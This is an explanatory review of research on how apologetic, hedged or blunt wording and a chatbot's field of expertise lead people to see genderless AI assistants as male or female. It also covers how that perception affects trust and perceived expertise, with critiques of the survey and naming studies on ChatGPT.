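# How Gendered Language Cues Shape Trust in AI Assistants and Their Perceived Expertise

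## How an assistant without a gender comes to be given one

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. People often treat them as male or female. Researchers in psychology, linguistics and computer science study when this happens and whether it changes how far people believe an assistant, how they behave towards it, and what they think of actual women and men. This research began with talking computers in the 1990s, grew with the voice assistants of the 2010s, and now includes text chatbots, most of which have no stated gender.

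Voice assistants often came with clear signs of a gender, usually female. Seymour, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants*, note that Alexa's replies described it as "female in character", that an engineer called Google Assistant "a young woman from Colorado", and that Siri is a Scandinavian woman's name. Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022), in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants*, cite a count in which about 70% of voice assistants offered only a female voice. Amazon said it gave Alexa a female voice because customers preferred one when it tested several male and female voices. UNESCO, the United Nations' education and culture agency, objected in 2019 that such products cast women as eager-to-please helpers.

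Mooshammer and Etzrodt point out that listeners sometimes regard even a female-voiced assistant as neutral or as something else. *Alexa, Google, Siri* reviews research showing that people also assign a binary gender to voices that designers have made ambiguous. It therefore helps to distinguish the maker's intention from *perceived gender*, which is how masculine or feminine people judge an assistant to be.

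A text chatbot such as ChatGPT is a *non-gendered assistant*, meaning that its makers give it no gendered name, voice, face or pronoun. Readers can still infer a gender from its wording and subject matter. For example, if someone asks why a program keeps crashing, one assistant might reply, "The fault is in line 12. Replace the loop." Another might reply, "Sorry about that! I think it might be line 12, so perhaps try replacing the loop?" Both give the same diagnosis, but the second adds an apology and hedging. These are *gendered linguistic cues*, features of wording that people associate with women or men. The topic can also be a cue. *Expertise framing* means presenting an assistant as skilled in a field that people associate with one gender, such as programming or childcare.

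### Social rules applied to computers

The idea that people would extend such associations to a machine comes largely from Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University. In his talk *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass (1992) reported experiments in which experienced computer users judged machines by rules made for people, such as the rule that praise from others is worth more than self-praise. The theory takes its name from a 1994 paper that Nass and colleagues published under the same main title.

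One of the 1994 experiments tested whether people are polite to computers. People tend to assess someone's performance more kindly when that person asks them about it than when a third party does. Students took a lesson and a test from a desktop computer that had no face or voice and never called itself "I". The computer then praised its own teaching. Half of the students rated the lesson on that computer and half on an identical one in another room. With ten students in each group, the ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other.

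In 1997 Nass, Youngme Moon and Nancy Green applied the method to gender. A computer tutored participants in "computers and technology" and "love and relationships", giving the same lessons in either a recorded male or a recorded female voice. A second computer, with a different recorded voice, then praised the tutor. Participants rated the female-voiced tutor as more informative about relationships and less informative about technology than the male-voiced one, and they found praise from a male voice more convincing. Afterwards, they all said that the voice had made no difference and that gender stereotyping of a computer would be ludicrous. Their denial is a good reason to distrust surveys that simply ask users whether an assistant's gender matters to them.

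Nass and colleagues explained these results by evolution. For nearly all of human history only people talked, so they argued that anything that talks triggers social responses automatically, even in people who are used to computers. The claim about experienced users has not held up well. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023; CASA stands for "computers are social actors") repeated the politeness experiment from the original scripts with 132 participants. Both groups averaged 5.7, so the effect did not reappear. Heyselaar suggests that the effect occurs only with technology that is still new to people, but also that people used to networked devices may assume the second computer passes their answers to the first, and so be polite to both. Both groups scored about as high as the polite group of 1994, which counts slightly against the novelty explanation,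 though ratings from different countries, three decades apart, are hardly comparable.

The gender result is no more reliable. When 85 undergraduates at the University of California, Davis, took a modern version of the 1997 lesson with Amazon's synthetic voices, they rated male and female voices alike for competence, knowledge, helpfulness and likability, whichever subject the voice taught. They rated voices with a Spanish accent lower for competence, knowledge and helpfulness, so they still judged machines socially, but not by gender.

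Later versions of the theory give experience a larger role. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a proposal that frequent users gradually develop "human-media" scripts, habits specific to machines that replace the ones they use with people. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) takes the failed replication into account but still predicts that the theory will hold for chatbots, because they are newer than desktop computers and give richer social signals. That prediction is reasonable, but it needs its own experiments because the classic studies are not enough to support it, especially for assistants without a voice.

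### Warmth, competence and the step to a gender

The gender people assign to an assistant, if any, depends on what they believe about women and men. Psychologists commonly describe such beliefs on two dimensions, *warmth* (how friendly and well-meaning someone seems) and *competence* (how capable they seem). Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) proposed in *A model of (often mixed) stereotype content* that many stereotypes are high on one dimension and low on the other, and that people infer competence from status. One of their examples is the housewife, who is stereotyped as sweet and harmless. Traditional gender stereotypes portray women as warmer and men as more competent.

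An assistant fits this scheme awkwardly because it acts as both servant and expert. Its obliging manner points towards the warm, low-status corner of the model, while its expertise points towards the opposite corner. Designers of the 2010s voice assistants emphasised the servant role. When a chatbot corrects a user's statistics homework, it acts as an expert, and the traditional stereotype would favour seeing it as male.

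The traditional stereotype has changed, however. *Gender stereotypes have changed* (Eagly, Nater and colleagues, 2020) combined 16 representative US opinion polls from 1946 to 2018, with 30,093 respondents, and found that the belief that women and men are equally competent spread over that period. A quarter of respondents still saw a difference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *It's official* (2019), and most of these thought women were more competent. Men's perceived lead in *agency*, the cluster of traits that includes ambition and courage, did not change. Alice Eagly, who led the study, told Northwestern University that people still see women as less decisive, which counts against them as leaders. For American readers at least, a decisive tone may therefore be a stronger masculine cue than a correct answer.

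There is a further step in the reasoning that is easy to miss. A stereotype runs from a group to a trait: this is a man, so he is probably decisive. The reader of a chatbot has to go backwards, from the trait to the group. Probability theory has a rule for that direction:

odds of "male" after the cue = odds of "male" before the cue × (how common the cue is among men ÷ how common it is among women)

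Readers don't make this calculation consciously, and the frequencies that matter are the ones they believe, true or not. The rule shows that a male reading can come from the cues in a reply or from what the reader assumed beforehand. A reader who starts with even odds and thinks that apologies are twice as common among women will reach odds of two to one for "female" after an apology. Another reader may start at three to one for "male" before seeing a word, a tendency that researchers call the *male default*. The same apology leaves this reader at three to two, still for "male". A feminine cue can shift perceived gender without reversing it, and an experiment that records only the final choice between "male" and "female" will miss that shift.

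### Trust, perceived expertise and accuracy

*Perceived expertise* is how competent and knowledgeable people judge an assistant to be. *Trust* is their willingness to believe it or rely on it. The two usually go together, but a person may think an assistant very knowledgeable about medicine and still refuse to act on its advice about a lump. Accuracy is how often the assistant's answers are right, regardless of what people think of them.

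Experiments differ in whether they measure trust or perceived expertise. The 1997 tutoring study asked for ratings of informativeness, a measure of perceived expertise. A later experiment came closer to measuring trust as behaviour. A computer with a synthetic male or female voice argued for one side of a series of dilemmas, and participants then made their choices. They went along with the "male" computer more often, but found the voice of their own gender more trustworthy. Reporting only that gender "affects trust" therefore leaves out which measure changed.

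Accuracy matters because more trust is not always better. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, warn that people may overestimate what a human-like system can do and then use it unsafely. If people rely more on one of two versions of an assistant that give identical answers, the difference cannot be due to accuracy. Whether they trust the favoured version too much or the other too little depends on how accurate the answers were, which a study of ratings alone does not measure.

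### Representational harm

Much of the concern about gendered assistants is about harm to women as a group, more than to the individual user. This is usually called *representational harm*. In 2017, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues distinguished it from allocative harm, which *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) summarises as withholding opportunities or resources from people or groups. According to *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), a system does representational harm when it shows some social groups in a less favourable light than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist.

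Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, a report on a 2017 lecture by Crawford, gives an example of each kind of harm. A bank's software does allocative harm when it keeps rejecting women's mortgage applications, because it denies them loans. An image search for "CEO" that returns almost only men, as Google's did in 2015, presents running a company as something men do, though it denies nobody a loan or a job. Crawford argued that this is a harm whether or not a resource is at stake.

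Blodgett and colleagues take the same view in their survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty of the papers gave allocative harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Some researchers justified work on stereotypes by citing later effects on hiring that they had imagined but never measured. Researchers writing about gendered chatbots can easily make the same mistake by assuming, without measuring it, that an assistant's tone of voice affects women's careers.

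Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, define representational harm by separating what a system does from what happens as a result. A system can stereotype, demean or erase social groups with words, and the harm is the result, chiefly that an unjust ranking of those groups becomes more entrenched. In their account, this can happen as soon as the system produces the words, while people's beliefs may change then or later. Flattering generalisations also count as stereotypes. Corvi and colleagues contrast their scheme with one by Jennifer Chien and David Danks, who define the harm by how representations affect people's minds, such as their stress or their understanding of their own identity.

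Non-gendered assistants are a hard case for both approaches. Unlike the overt stereotype "women are bad at programming", the sentence "The fault is in line 12" mentions no group, so a reader who pictures a man behind it has supplied the gender. Corvi and colleagues concentrate on single utterances and leave patterns across many outputs to later work, so their categories do not directly cover a chatbot whose answers are blunt about code and apologetic about childcare. A claim that such a chatbot causes harm has to rest on evidence about its readers.

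### The chain from wording to beliefs

The evidence covers a sequence of four steps: a cue in the wording or topic, the gender people perceive, how they trust or treat the assistant, and their beliefs about actual women and men. Most experiments test one or two of these steps.

To establish a gender cue, researchers have to show that people associate a way of writing with women or men when the content stays the same, and that assistants write that way. An experimenter can script a chatbot to apologise in every line, but people's reactions to it are weak evidence of how they would react to products that don't.

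Perceived gender is hard to measure because asking about it can lead people to assign a gender they hadn't perceived. A form that offers only "male" and "female" will record a gender for every assistant. Better evidence comes from forms that also offer "neither", from separate scales for masculinity and femininity, or from the pronouns people use without being asked about gender.

It is difficult to separate the effect of perceived gender on trust and treatment from the direct effect of the words. "I think it might be line 12" may lower a reader's confidence because it sounds feminine, or because it expresses doubt, as hedges are meant to. An experimenter can separate the two effects by keeping the wording fixed and changing only a name or a label. Measuring perceived gender and checking statistically whether it accounts for the difference is a weaker test, since something else may have influenced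 both the perception and the reader's response. If perceived gender does affect trust or treatment, it can harm users, for instance when they reject correct advice, but it doesn't directly wrong a woman, because the assistant is not one.

The last link is *spillover*, a change in beliefs about real women or men caused by contact with a gendered machine. To show it, a study must measure those beliefs and compare people who used different versions of an assistant, preferably over weeks and with a delay before the final test. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (2025) says it is unclear how people's behaviour towards AI assistants affects the way they treat one another. Asking people whether an assistant harms society is no substitute for measuring their beliefs about women and men. In one of the studies in *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed*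 (2024), participants' ratings of harm to society correlated so strongly with their own discomfort that the two were nearly the same measurement.

How much of the chain a critic must establish depends on the kind of harm. If a demeaning portrayal is enough, as Crawford and Blodgett and colleagues hold, the critic must establish the cue and the perceived gender, and then show that the resulting portrayal of women or men is stereotyped or belittling. The claim that assistants make people more sexist requires all four links. If each of the three steps between the links had a correlation of 0.3, a respectable size in psychology, and the cue worked by no other route, the correlation between the cue and the final beliefs would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027. A study would need more than ten thousand participants to have a good chance of detecting that. Years of daily use might have a larger effect,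 but a study of a hundred or so students in a single session could miss the effect entirely, so a null result from one would not show that it is absent.

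## Studies of ChatGPT: people who must choose a gender mostly choose male

A few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, Wong and Kim, two marketing researchers at Yale, tested whether people thought of it as male or female. *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female* (2023) reports five studies with 1,552 participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers preregistered all five studies, recording their predictions and planned analyses in advance. The studies bear on the first link in the chain, from a cue to perceived gender, but did not measure trust or perceived expertise.

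Traditional stereotypes associate an assistant's role as a helper with women and its expertise with men. Wong and Kim predicted that people would see ChatGPT as male because of its skills, but as female if they saw it being warm.

### Two answers and no middle

In Study 1, 501 people each watched one of four randomly assigned videos, about a minute long, in which a user had ChatGPT explain the theory of evolution, draft an email, help with Python code or summarise a news article. Half of the participants then had to choose "male" or "female" as ChatGPT's gender, and 75% of them chose male.

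The other half answered on a scale from 1 to 8. Wong and Kim chose an even number of points so that people with a faint association couldn't hide it by choosing the middle. The average answer was 4.00, half a point from the midpoint of 4.5, in what they report as the male direction. The effect size, *d*, was 0.42, meaning that the gap was 0.42 times the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. The typical lean was slight, since 4 is the mildest answer on that side of the scale.

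The paper probably prints this scale's labels the wrong way round. It gives 1 as "Definitely female" and 8 as "Definitely male", so an average of 4.00 would lean female. But people who watched the same videos and had to choose a gender mostly chose male. Because participants were randomly assigned to one question or the other, the group using the scale is unlikely to have leaned female. This mistake matters most for Study 5, which relied on this scale alone.

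The male lean appeared across tasks. When forced to choose, a clear majority chose male after each of the four videos. On the scale, the lean was statistically significant for three videos but too small to be sure of for the email video.

### Adding a neutral answer

Study 2 used a new video, in which ChatGPT explained Hegel's philosophy to a user. About half of the 201 participants could choose "male", "neutral" or "female". This time 93% of them chose neutral, 7% chose male and nobody chose female.

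Wong and Kim correctly point out that participants still chose "male" over "female" more often than chance would explain, but 7% of this group is seven people. If the seven had chosen by coin toss, all of them would have landed on "male" once in 128 attempts, hence the reported probability of just under 0.008. The other participants used a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, and their average was 3.90. This passed the usual threshold for significance only because the researchers had planned a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference just in the predicted direction. The totals given elsewhere in the paper imply that only about 13 of these 100 people chose anything other than the midpoint.

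The 75% in Study 1 suggests that people who would rather not give ChatGPT a gender lean toward male when they have to choose. Suppose that the two groups were alike, so that 7% of the people in Study 1 would have said "male" and 93% "neutral" if the form had allowed it. If the neutral people had guessed at random, about 54% of the whole group would have chosen male (7% plus half of 93%). To reach 75%, nearly three quarters of the neutral people must have chosen male. The comparison is rough because the videos differed.

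Requiring people to choose a gender may still have created some of the lean toward male. If so, their answers are a poor guide to how people see ChatGPT in ordinary use, when nobody asks them to choose.

### Asking for a name

Studies 3 and 4 asked about gender indirectly. In Study 3, 400 people read only that ChatGPT was "an artificial-intelligence chatbot that can hold conversations with humans". They gave it a human first name, and on the next page they said whether that name was mostly male, mostly female or neither.

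Participants classed 275 of the names as male, 66 as female and 59 as neither. Wong and Kim had planned to leave out the "neither" names, so their headline figure is 81% male, or 275 of the 341 names classed as male or female. Of all 400 names people gave ChatGPT, 69% were classed as male.

Study 4 repeated the task with 150 people who first watched ChatGPT summarise a news article. They gave it 108 male names (72%), 19 female names and 23 that they classed as neither. Among the gendered names, 85% were male.

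Participants might have disguised their choices, for example by naming ChatGPT "Alex" with a man in mind and then calling the name neutral. Wong and Kim therefore also classified the names with software that uses American birth records, and the results barely changed. Of the names the software could classify, 83% were male in Study 3 and 84% in Study 4. Participants might also have chosen "Chad", the most popular name in both studies, because it sounds like "Chat". But the second most popular name was "Bob", and when Wong and Kim removed every name beginning with "Ch", 78% of the remaining gendered names were male in Study 3 and 83% in Study 4.

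A naming task has the advantage of not mentioning gender until people have answered, but it asks for a *human* name, and most English first names belong mainly to one sex. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT as a machine still has to give a name, and few neutral ones come to mind, so the task resembles the forced choice. This may be why only 15% of the names were neutral when 93% of the people in Study 2 chose the neutral answer. Some names also refer to a particular character. Three people chose "Hal", presumably after the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and a few chose "Einstein", but there were too few of these to explain the result.

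### When ChatGPT comforts someone

In Study 5, 300 people watched one of two videos, in which ChatGPT either summarised a news article, as before, or gave a user emotional support, as a therapist would. Both groups then used the eight-point scale from Study 1.

With the labels corrected, ratings from people who watched the summary again leaned slightly male (an average of 4.13). Ratings from those who watched the emotional support leaned slightly female (4.83), and only 31% of that group gave a rating on the male side. The groups differed by 0.70 points, or *d* = 0.56, a medium effect by the usual convention. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the emotional support would give the more feminine rating about 65% of the time.

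This is the most useful of the five studies, because it changed a cue and found that perceived gender changed with it. However, it does not show which cue was responsible. Comforting a distressed user differs from summarising the news in task, subject and almost certainly wording. The study also used only one video for each kind of help, so something peculiar to either video could have affected the result. Because expertise framing and gendered linguistic cues changed together, separating their effects would take an experiment that varies one and holds the other constant.

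### How the question changes the result

A later poll shows even more clearly how the question affects the answer. In December 2025 the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 American adults whether they believed that ChatGPT "is male, female, some other gender, or has no gender". According to Verasight's *Most Americans say ChatGPT has no gender*, 82% chose no gender, 7% female and 5% male. The gap between female and male could be due to chance.

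The table gives each answer as a share of everyone who got the question, including those who gave a neutral answer.

| Question | People | Male | Female | Neutral, neither or no gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female? (Wong and Kim, Study 1) | 250 | 75% | 25% | not offered |
| Male, neutral or female? (Study 2) | 101 | 7% | 0% | 93% |
| Give it a human name (Study 3) | 400 | 69% | 17% | 15% |
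| Give it a human name, after a video (Study 4) | 150 | 72% | 13% | 15% |
| Male, female, some other gender or no gender? (Verasight) | 1,000 | 5% | 7% | 82% |

The share of people who see ChatGPT as male could be reported as three quarters or about one in twenty, depending on the row. Wong and Kim pooled their five studies and found that 71% of the 1,289 people who leaned toward seeing ChatGPT as male or female leaned toward male, or 59% of all 1,552 participants. Neither percentage estimates how common the perception is in the population, because both depend on how many people happened to get a question without a neutral answer.

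The wording of the Verasight question matters as well as its options. Verasight asked what people *believe* ChatGPT is, whereas Wong and Kim asked how people *perceived* it. A sensible adult knows that software has no gender, and can truthfully answer "no gender" to Verasight while still finding that "he" comes more naturally than "she". The poll is therefore good evidence that few Americans think ChatGPT is literally male or female, but much weaker evidence that Americans have no gendered impression of it.

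Seaborn, Steeds and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender*, reviewed how researchers measure the gender that people see in chatbots, robots and virtual characters, and found no agreed standard. In a third of the studies, researchers had given a machine a gender and never checked whether participants perceived it. Seaborn and colleagues also warn that researchers can distort results by limiting the answer options. A forced choice between male and female is a clear example, but a neutral option gives people an easy way to avoid looking sexist. A forced choice is therefore better for detecting whether people lean slightly towards male or female, while a question with a neutral option is better for estimating how many people will openly give the assistant a gender.

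### Measures that do not ask outright

Psychologists use *explicit* measures to ask people directly what they think, and *implicit* measures to infer it from other behavior, such as the pronouns people use or how quickly they pair words. Implicit measures are useful here because they avoid forcing people to choose a gender or prompting them to give a polite answer.

*He or She?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used both explicit and implicit measures to study chatbots with no stated gender. According to the summary in *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026), people showed a male default on both, although the occupation associated with the chatbot could alter it. Because the measures agree, the male default is harder to dismiss as a by-product of badly designed forms. The influence of occupation fits Study 5, in which the same program seemed more male or more female depending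 on the work it did.

According to Fadaei and colleagues, people linked gendered traits and stereotypes to ChatGPT's capabilities and its way of communicating. In *Is ChatGPT Gender-Neutral?*, Steeds, Seaborn and colleagues (2026) concluded that implicit stereotyping persists over time and as people gain experience. Heyselaar has suggested that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new to them, but if novelty were the whole explanation, the stereotyping should have faded as ChatGPT became familiar.

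However, implicit stereotyping is not quite the same as perceived gender. Someone can associate ChatGPT with logic, and logic with men, without associating ChatGPT with men. Seaborn and colleagues similarly note that tools built on stereotypes of human beings do not directly measure what gender, if any, people see in a machine. Persistent implicit stereotyping is therefore compatible with a poll in which 82% of people say that ChatGPT has no gender, and it is weaker evidence for a male default than a pronoun or a name would be.

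### Competence, or the male as the norm

There are two main explanations for the male default. One, which Wong and Kim favour, is that ChatGPT seems competent and people stereotypically associate competence with men. The other is that people treat male as the *unmarked norm*, meaning they assume a person is male when nothing indicates otherwise. This norm applies regardless of competence, as when someone calls a squirrel in the garden "he" without looking closely.

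If competence causes the male lean, the lean should be weak until people see the assistant do something clever, whereas if the norm causes it, the lean should be there from the start. Study 3 comes closest to testing this, and its results favour the norm. Participants had seen nothing of ChatGPT in the experiment, yet 81% of the gendered names they gave it were male. In Study 4, where participants watched it summarise an article, the figure was only slightly higher, at 85%. With samples of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anything from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 12.

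ChatGPT was widely covered in the news in early 2023, so many participants must have known what it could do, which could have influenced their answers. Wong and Kim asked participants whether they had heard of it or used it, but did not report separate results for those who had not. An invented chatbot with an unfamiliar name would have been a better test.

Other evidence for the norm comes from cases that competence can hardly explain. Wong and Kim cite experiments by Wardle and colleagues in which people judged the faces they saw in objects such as kettles and electrical sockets to be male far more often than female. *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024) cites research, mostly in English and from Western countries, in which people assumed that a character of unknown gender was a man, although ChatGPT did not generally come across as masculine when it used a neutral Japanese pronoun. Fadaei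 and colleagues suggest that the unmarked norm may also explain why chatbots told to be "neither masculine nor feminine" still came across as slightly masculine.

The best evidence for the stereotype explanation is the reversal in Study 5, where emotional support made ChatGPT seem female. A stereotype of women as warm can explain this result, but the norm alone cannot. The result shows that warmth makes an assistant seem more female, but not that competence makes it seem more male, which is the other half of the explanation. Testing that would require comparing a competent assistant with one that had shown neither competence nor warmth. The closest comparison, between Studies 3 and 4, found little difference.

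The competence half of the explanation also relies on the dated premise that people think men are more competent in general. Polls analysed by Eagly and colleagues show that few Americans still thought so by 2018, so ChatGPT's general competence should not make it seem male. A narrower version of the explanation is still possible, because people may associate particular kinds of work with men or women whatever they think about competence overall. Han and colleagues' finding that occupation matters also suggests this.

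The two explanations can also work together, as the odds rule in the previous section suggests. The norm would set the starting odds, and stereotypes would determine how far each cue moves them. Summarising an article would barely change the odds, while comforting someone would be a strong enough cue to reverse them. This combined account fits all five studies better than the competence stereotype alone.

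Wong and Kim also mention the possibility that men wrote most of ChatGPT's training text, which would make its style sound male. Study 3 is evidence that this isn't the full explanation, because its participants read nothing ChatGPT had written, though some would have remembered its style from using it.

None of these explanations easily accounts for the Verasight poll, in which slightly more people called ChatGPT female than male. If the norm had shaped their answers, male should have been the more common choice among the few who gave it a gender, as it was in Study 2. Only about 42% of those who chose male or female in the poll chose male, compared with 71% in Wong and Kim's pooled studies.

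One possible reason is that ChatGPT's users changed. Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025) reports OpenAI's estimate that as many as 80% of users were male in the first weeks after its release, while by June 2025 slightly more users had typically female names than typically male ones. People may have pictured a man partly because they associated ChatGPT with the men using it, and this association may have weakened as more women started using it. This explanation is speculative, and the comparison does not establish a trend because the poll used different wording and a different sample from the 2023 studies. Repeating Wong and Kim's studies with the same questions would show whether the male default has weakened since 2023.

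## Expertise and politeness: two experiments on assistants with no stated gender

In the last of Wong and Kim's studies, ChatGPT seemed more female when it comforted a user, but its task and wording had changed together. Wen Duan of Clemson University and colleagues Nathan McNeese and Lingyuan Li examined both kinds of cue in two experiments. Their paper, *Gender Stereotypes toward Non-gendered Generative AI*, was published in January 2025 in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction*. It covers assistants with no stated gender whose field of expertise or writing style people associate with women or men.

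Alexa has a female name and voice, but an assistant can also be designed without a gender. Duan, McNeese and Li found that removing the gender reduced stereotyping but did not end it. The way the assistant wrote could bring the stereotypes back, both when it used polite, apologetic and tentative language and when it didn't.

Stated this broadly, the findings show the direction of the effects but not their size. They leave open whether an assistant's field matters more than its tone, and whether removing its gender removed most of the stereotyping or only a little. The stereotypes are also about the assistant, not about actual women and men, so the experiments bear on the earlier links in the chain and not on spillover.

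The odds rule from the first section suggests why removing an assistant's gender should help only in part. The name Alexa is so much more common among women than among men that it is nearly enough by itself to make readers think of the assistant as a woman. Without a name or a voice, readers rely on weaker cues and their prior assumptions, and many assume the assistant is a man. A neutral design may therefore replace a strong female impression with a weak male one.

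### One answer written twice

Suppose that someone on holiday in the mountains asks an assistant why the pasta is taking so long to cook. Here are two possible replies, both invented for illustration:

> At 2,000 metres water boils at about 93°C instead of 100°C, so pasta cooks more slowly. Boil it for a few more minutes.

> Sorry your dinner is taking so long! I think it might be the altitude. At 2,000 metres water boils at about 93°C instead of 100°C, so pasta cooks more slowly. Could you perhaps boil it for a few more minutes?

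The two replies contain the same physics and advice, but the second adds an apology, a hedge and a polite request. People associate each of these with women for a different reason.

The apology contains no information about pasta. It shows concern for the cook's feelings, which fits the stereotype of women as warm. It also puts the assistant in a slightly lower position, since the assistant is apologising for the altitude, which it did not cause. But customer service staff of both sexes routinely apologise for things they didn't do, so some readers may think of a call centre rather than a woman.

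The request "Could you perhaps boil it?" phrases an instruction as a question, which leaves the listener free to refuse. The linguist Robin Lakoff argued in 1973 that society teaches women to speak this way. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026) lists politeness markers, hedges and indirect requests among the features that Lakoff and later researchers thought more common in women's language. People who can give orders have less need to ask nicely, so a polite request can also suggest low status, which traditional stereotypes assign to women.

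The hedge, "I think it might be the altitude", makes the assistant sound less decisive, and many Americans still see women as less decisive than men. Of the three cues, only the hedge changes what the answer claims, because it presents altitude as a possible cause rather than the cause. If the holiday flat has a weak stove, the hedged reply is more accurate.

Plain replies also have associations, often with masculinity. According to *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), research on language links men with authority, assertiveness, directness and the exchange of information. In a study by Fadaei and colleagues, some people who chatted with deliberately masculine models called the short replies "logical" or "to the point", though others found them rude.

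The association isn't confined to English speakers. In *Beyond or within the binary?*, Lai and Tang (2026) interviewed 12 young people in China who regularly used several generative AI systems. The participants consistently linked a rational, instructing tone with masculine authority and empathetic language with feminine care. The interviews show that the association makes sense to users in another language and culture, but 12 are too few to establish how common it is, and people who know that an interview is about gender will look for gender.

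### When politeness is missing

It is less obvious why the absence of apologies and hedges should suggest a gender, because a missing apology is usually weak evidence. Suppose a reader believes that 10% of women's messages and 5% of men's contain an apology. An apology then doubles the odds that the writer is a woman, while its absence raises the odds that the writer is a man by only about 6% (95/90).

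The result changes if the reader expects almost everyone to be polite. For example, if 90% of women and 80% of men would soften an instruction to a stranger, a softened instruction barely changes the reader's guess about gender, but a bare "Boil it" doubles the odds that it came from a man. People have had years of obliging assistants, so a curt one may affect their guess in the same way.

Alternatively, the plain reply may have no gendered effect, and people may simply keep assuming by default that the assistant is male. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by asking some people to rate how masculine the assistant seems before they read anything, and others after they read the plain reply. The second group should give higher ratings if bluntness is a cue, while the two groups should agree if people rely only on the default.

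### The field of expertise

The topic of the pasta example makes it harder to interpret. People stereotypically associate cooking with women, but the boiling point of water belongs to physics, which they associate with men. The blunt reply therefore combines a masculine style with a topic that could suggest either gender.

A chatbot's topic can affect its perceived gender more than its style does. One of Fadaei and colleagues' participants found a chatbot slightly masculine, even though its instructions were to be "very feminine", because its knowledge of mixed martial arts reminded the participant of men in the family. To make this association, the participant only had to know more men than women who follow the sport, not believe that men are cleverer than women.

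A researcher needs at least four versions of an assistant to find out how much each cue contributes: a blunt one and an apologetic one for engineering, and the same pair for childcare. If style has the same effect in both fields, the gap between the blunt and apologetic versions should be about the same size in each. A wider gap in one field means the cues interact. For instance, an apology might be more noticeable in engineering because people expect engineers to be confident.

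### How women and men actually write

Lakoff relied largely on intuition and the speech of people around her, but later researchers counted words. Newman and colleagues (2008) used software to sort the words in about 14,000 text samples into categories. Women used more words about psychological and social processes, while men referred more to the properties of objects and to impersonal topics. The differences were larger when the task left people freer to write as they liked.

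Leaper and Robnett (2011) combined earlier studies of tentative language, which includes hedges and tag questions such as "isn't it?". Women used it more than men, but the difference was small (*d* = 0.23). A randomly chosen woman would be more tentative than a randomly chosen man about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

A reader who knew these figures would infer very little about a writer's sex from a hedge. If the amount of hedging follows a bell curve with the same spread for each sex, the odds of "female" rise by a factor of e^(0.23 × 2), or about 1.6, for a writer who hedges two standard deviations more than the average for both sexes together. A reader who started from even odds would then think the writer 61% likely to be a woman, and one who started at three to one for "male" would still be at nearly two to one for "male". If a few hedges are enough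 to make an assistant seem clearly female, its readers must believe in a much larger difference than researchers have measured.

This is compatible with work on authorship profiling, in which, as *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* notes, software predicts a writer's gender from the text, because the software combines many features. Its success doesn't show that any one feature is a good guide to a writer's gender. One cue that multiplies the odds by 1.26 is nearly useless, while ten independent cues of that strength multiply them by about ten. The true gain is smaller because real cues are not independent, since people who hedge probably apologise more as well.

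The differences also vary with the situation. *Gender Perceptions in chatbots* (Prakash, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Twente, collects studies of English that found some feature more common in one sex. Women used more verbs ending in "-ing" when they described photographs, but men used more of them in public speaking. Six studies found longer sentences in women's language, while one found them in the essays of nine- and ten-year-old boys. Some researchers Prakash cites deny that women's and men's language differs significantly.

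Wording is a gendered linguistic cue when people believe that one sex uses it more, even if the belief is exaggerated or wrong. Apologies can be a cue because people have heard that women apologise too much. A real difference in usage need not be one. Few readers can have any opinion about which sex says "I am writing" more often, so an assistant could use that form constantly without seeming feminine.

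Assistants can produce these styles without being told to sound like a man or a woman. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* compared persuasive messages that language models wrote for female and male recipients. Across the models, messages to women scored higher on emotional appeal, politeness and attention to relationships, while messages to men were more direct and more focused on getting things done. These differences depended on the recipient's gender, and the study looked at persuasive messages rather than a chatbot's ordinary answers. It therefore shows that models reproduce the stereotyped styles, but not that an assistant sounds feminine whenever it talks about childcare.

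### A travel guide that says "really"

Prakash also ran a smaller, independent experiment to test whether wording alone can change perceived gender. It used three text chatbots that acted as travel guides. One used intensifiers such as "very" and "really", another used emotional language, and the third used neither. Several earlier studies had found both features more often in women's speech or writing, so Prakash predicted that each would make the chatbot seem more feminine.

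The design deals with some of the problems in the ChatGPT studies. Each participant used only one chatbot, so nobody could compare the versions and guess what had changed. All three chatbots had the same job. Participants rated masculinity, femininity and gender neutrality, so they could say the chatbot seemed like neither a man nor a woman. They also named it, described it in their own words and answered a standard questionnaire about masculine and feminine personality traits. Prakash also checked whether they had noticed the intensifiers and emotional words.

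The results leaned slightly in the predicted direction, but the differences were not statistically significant, so they are compatible with a small effect or with none. Detecting a small effect would take more participants than most master's students can recruit. If intensifiers changed perceived gender by 0.23 standard deviations, the size of the difference that Leaper and Robnett found in tentative speech, a researcher would need about 300 people per chatbot, or 900 in total, to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

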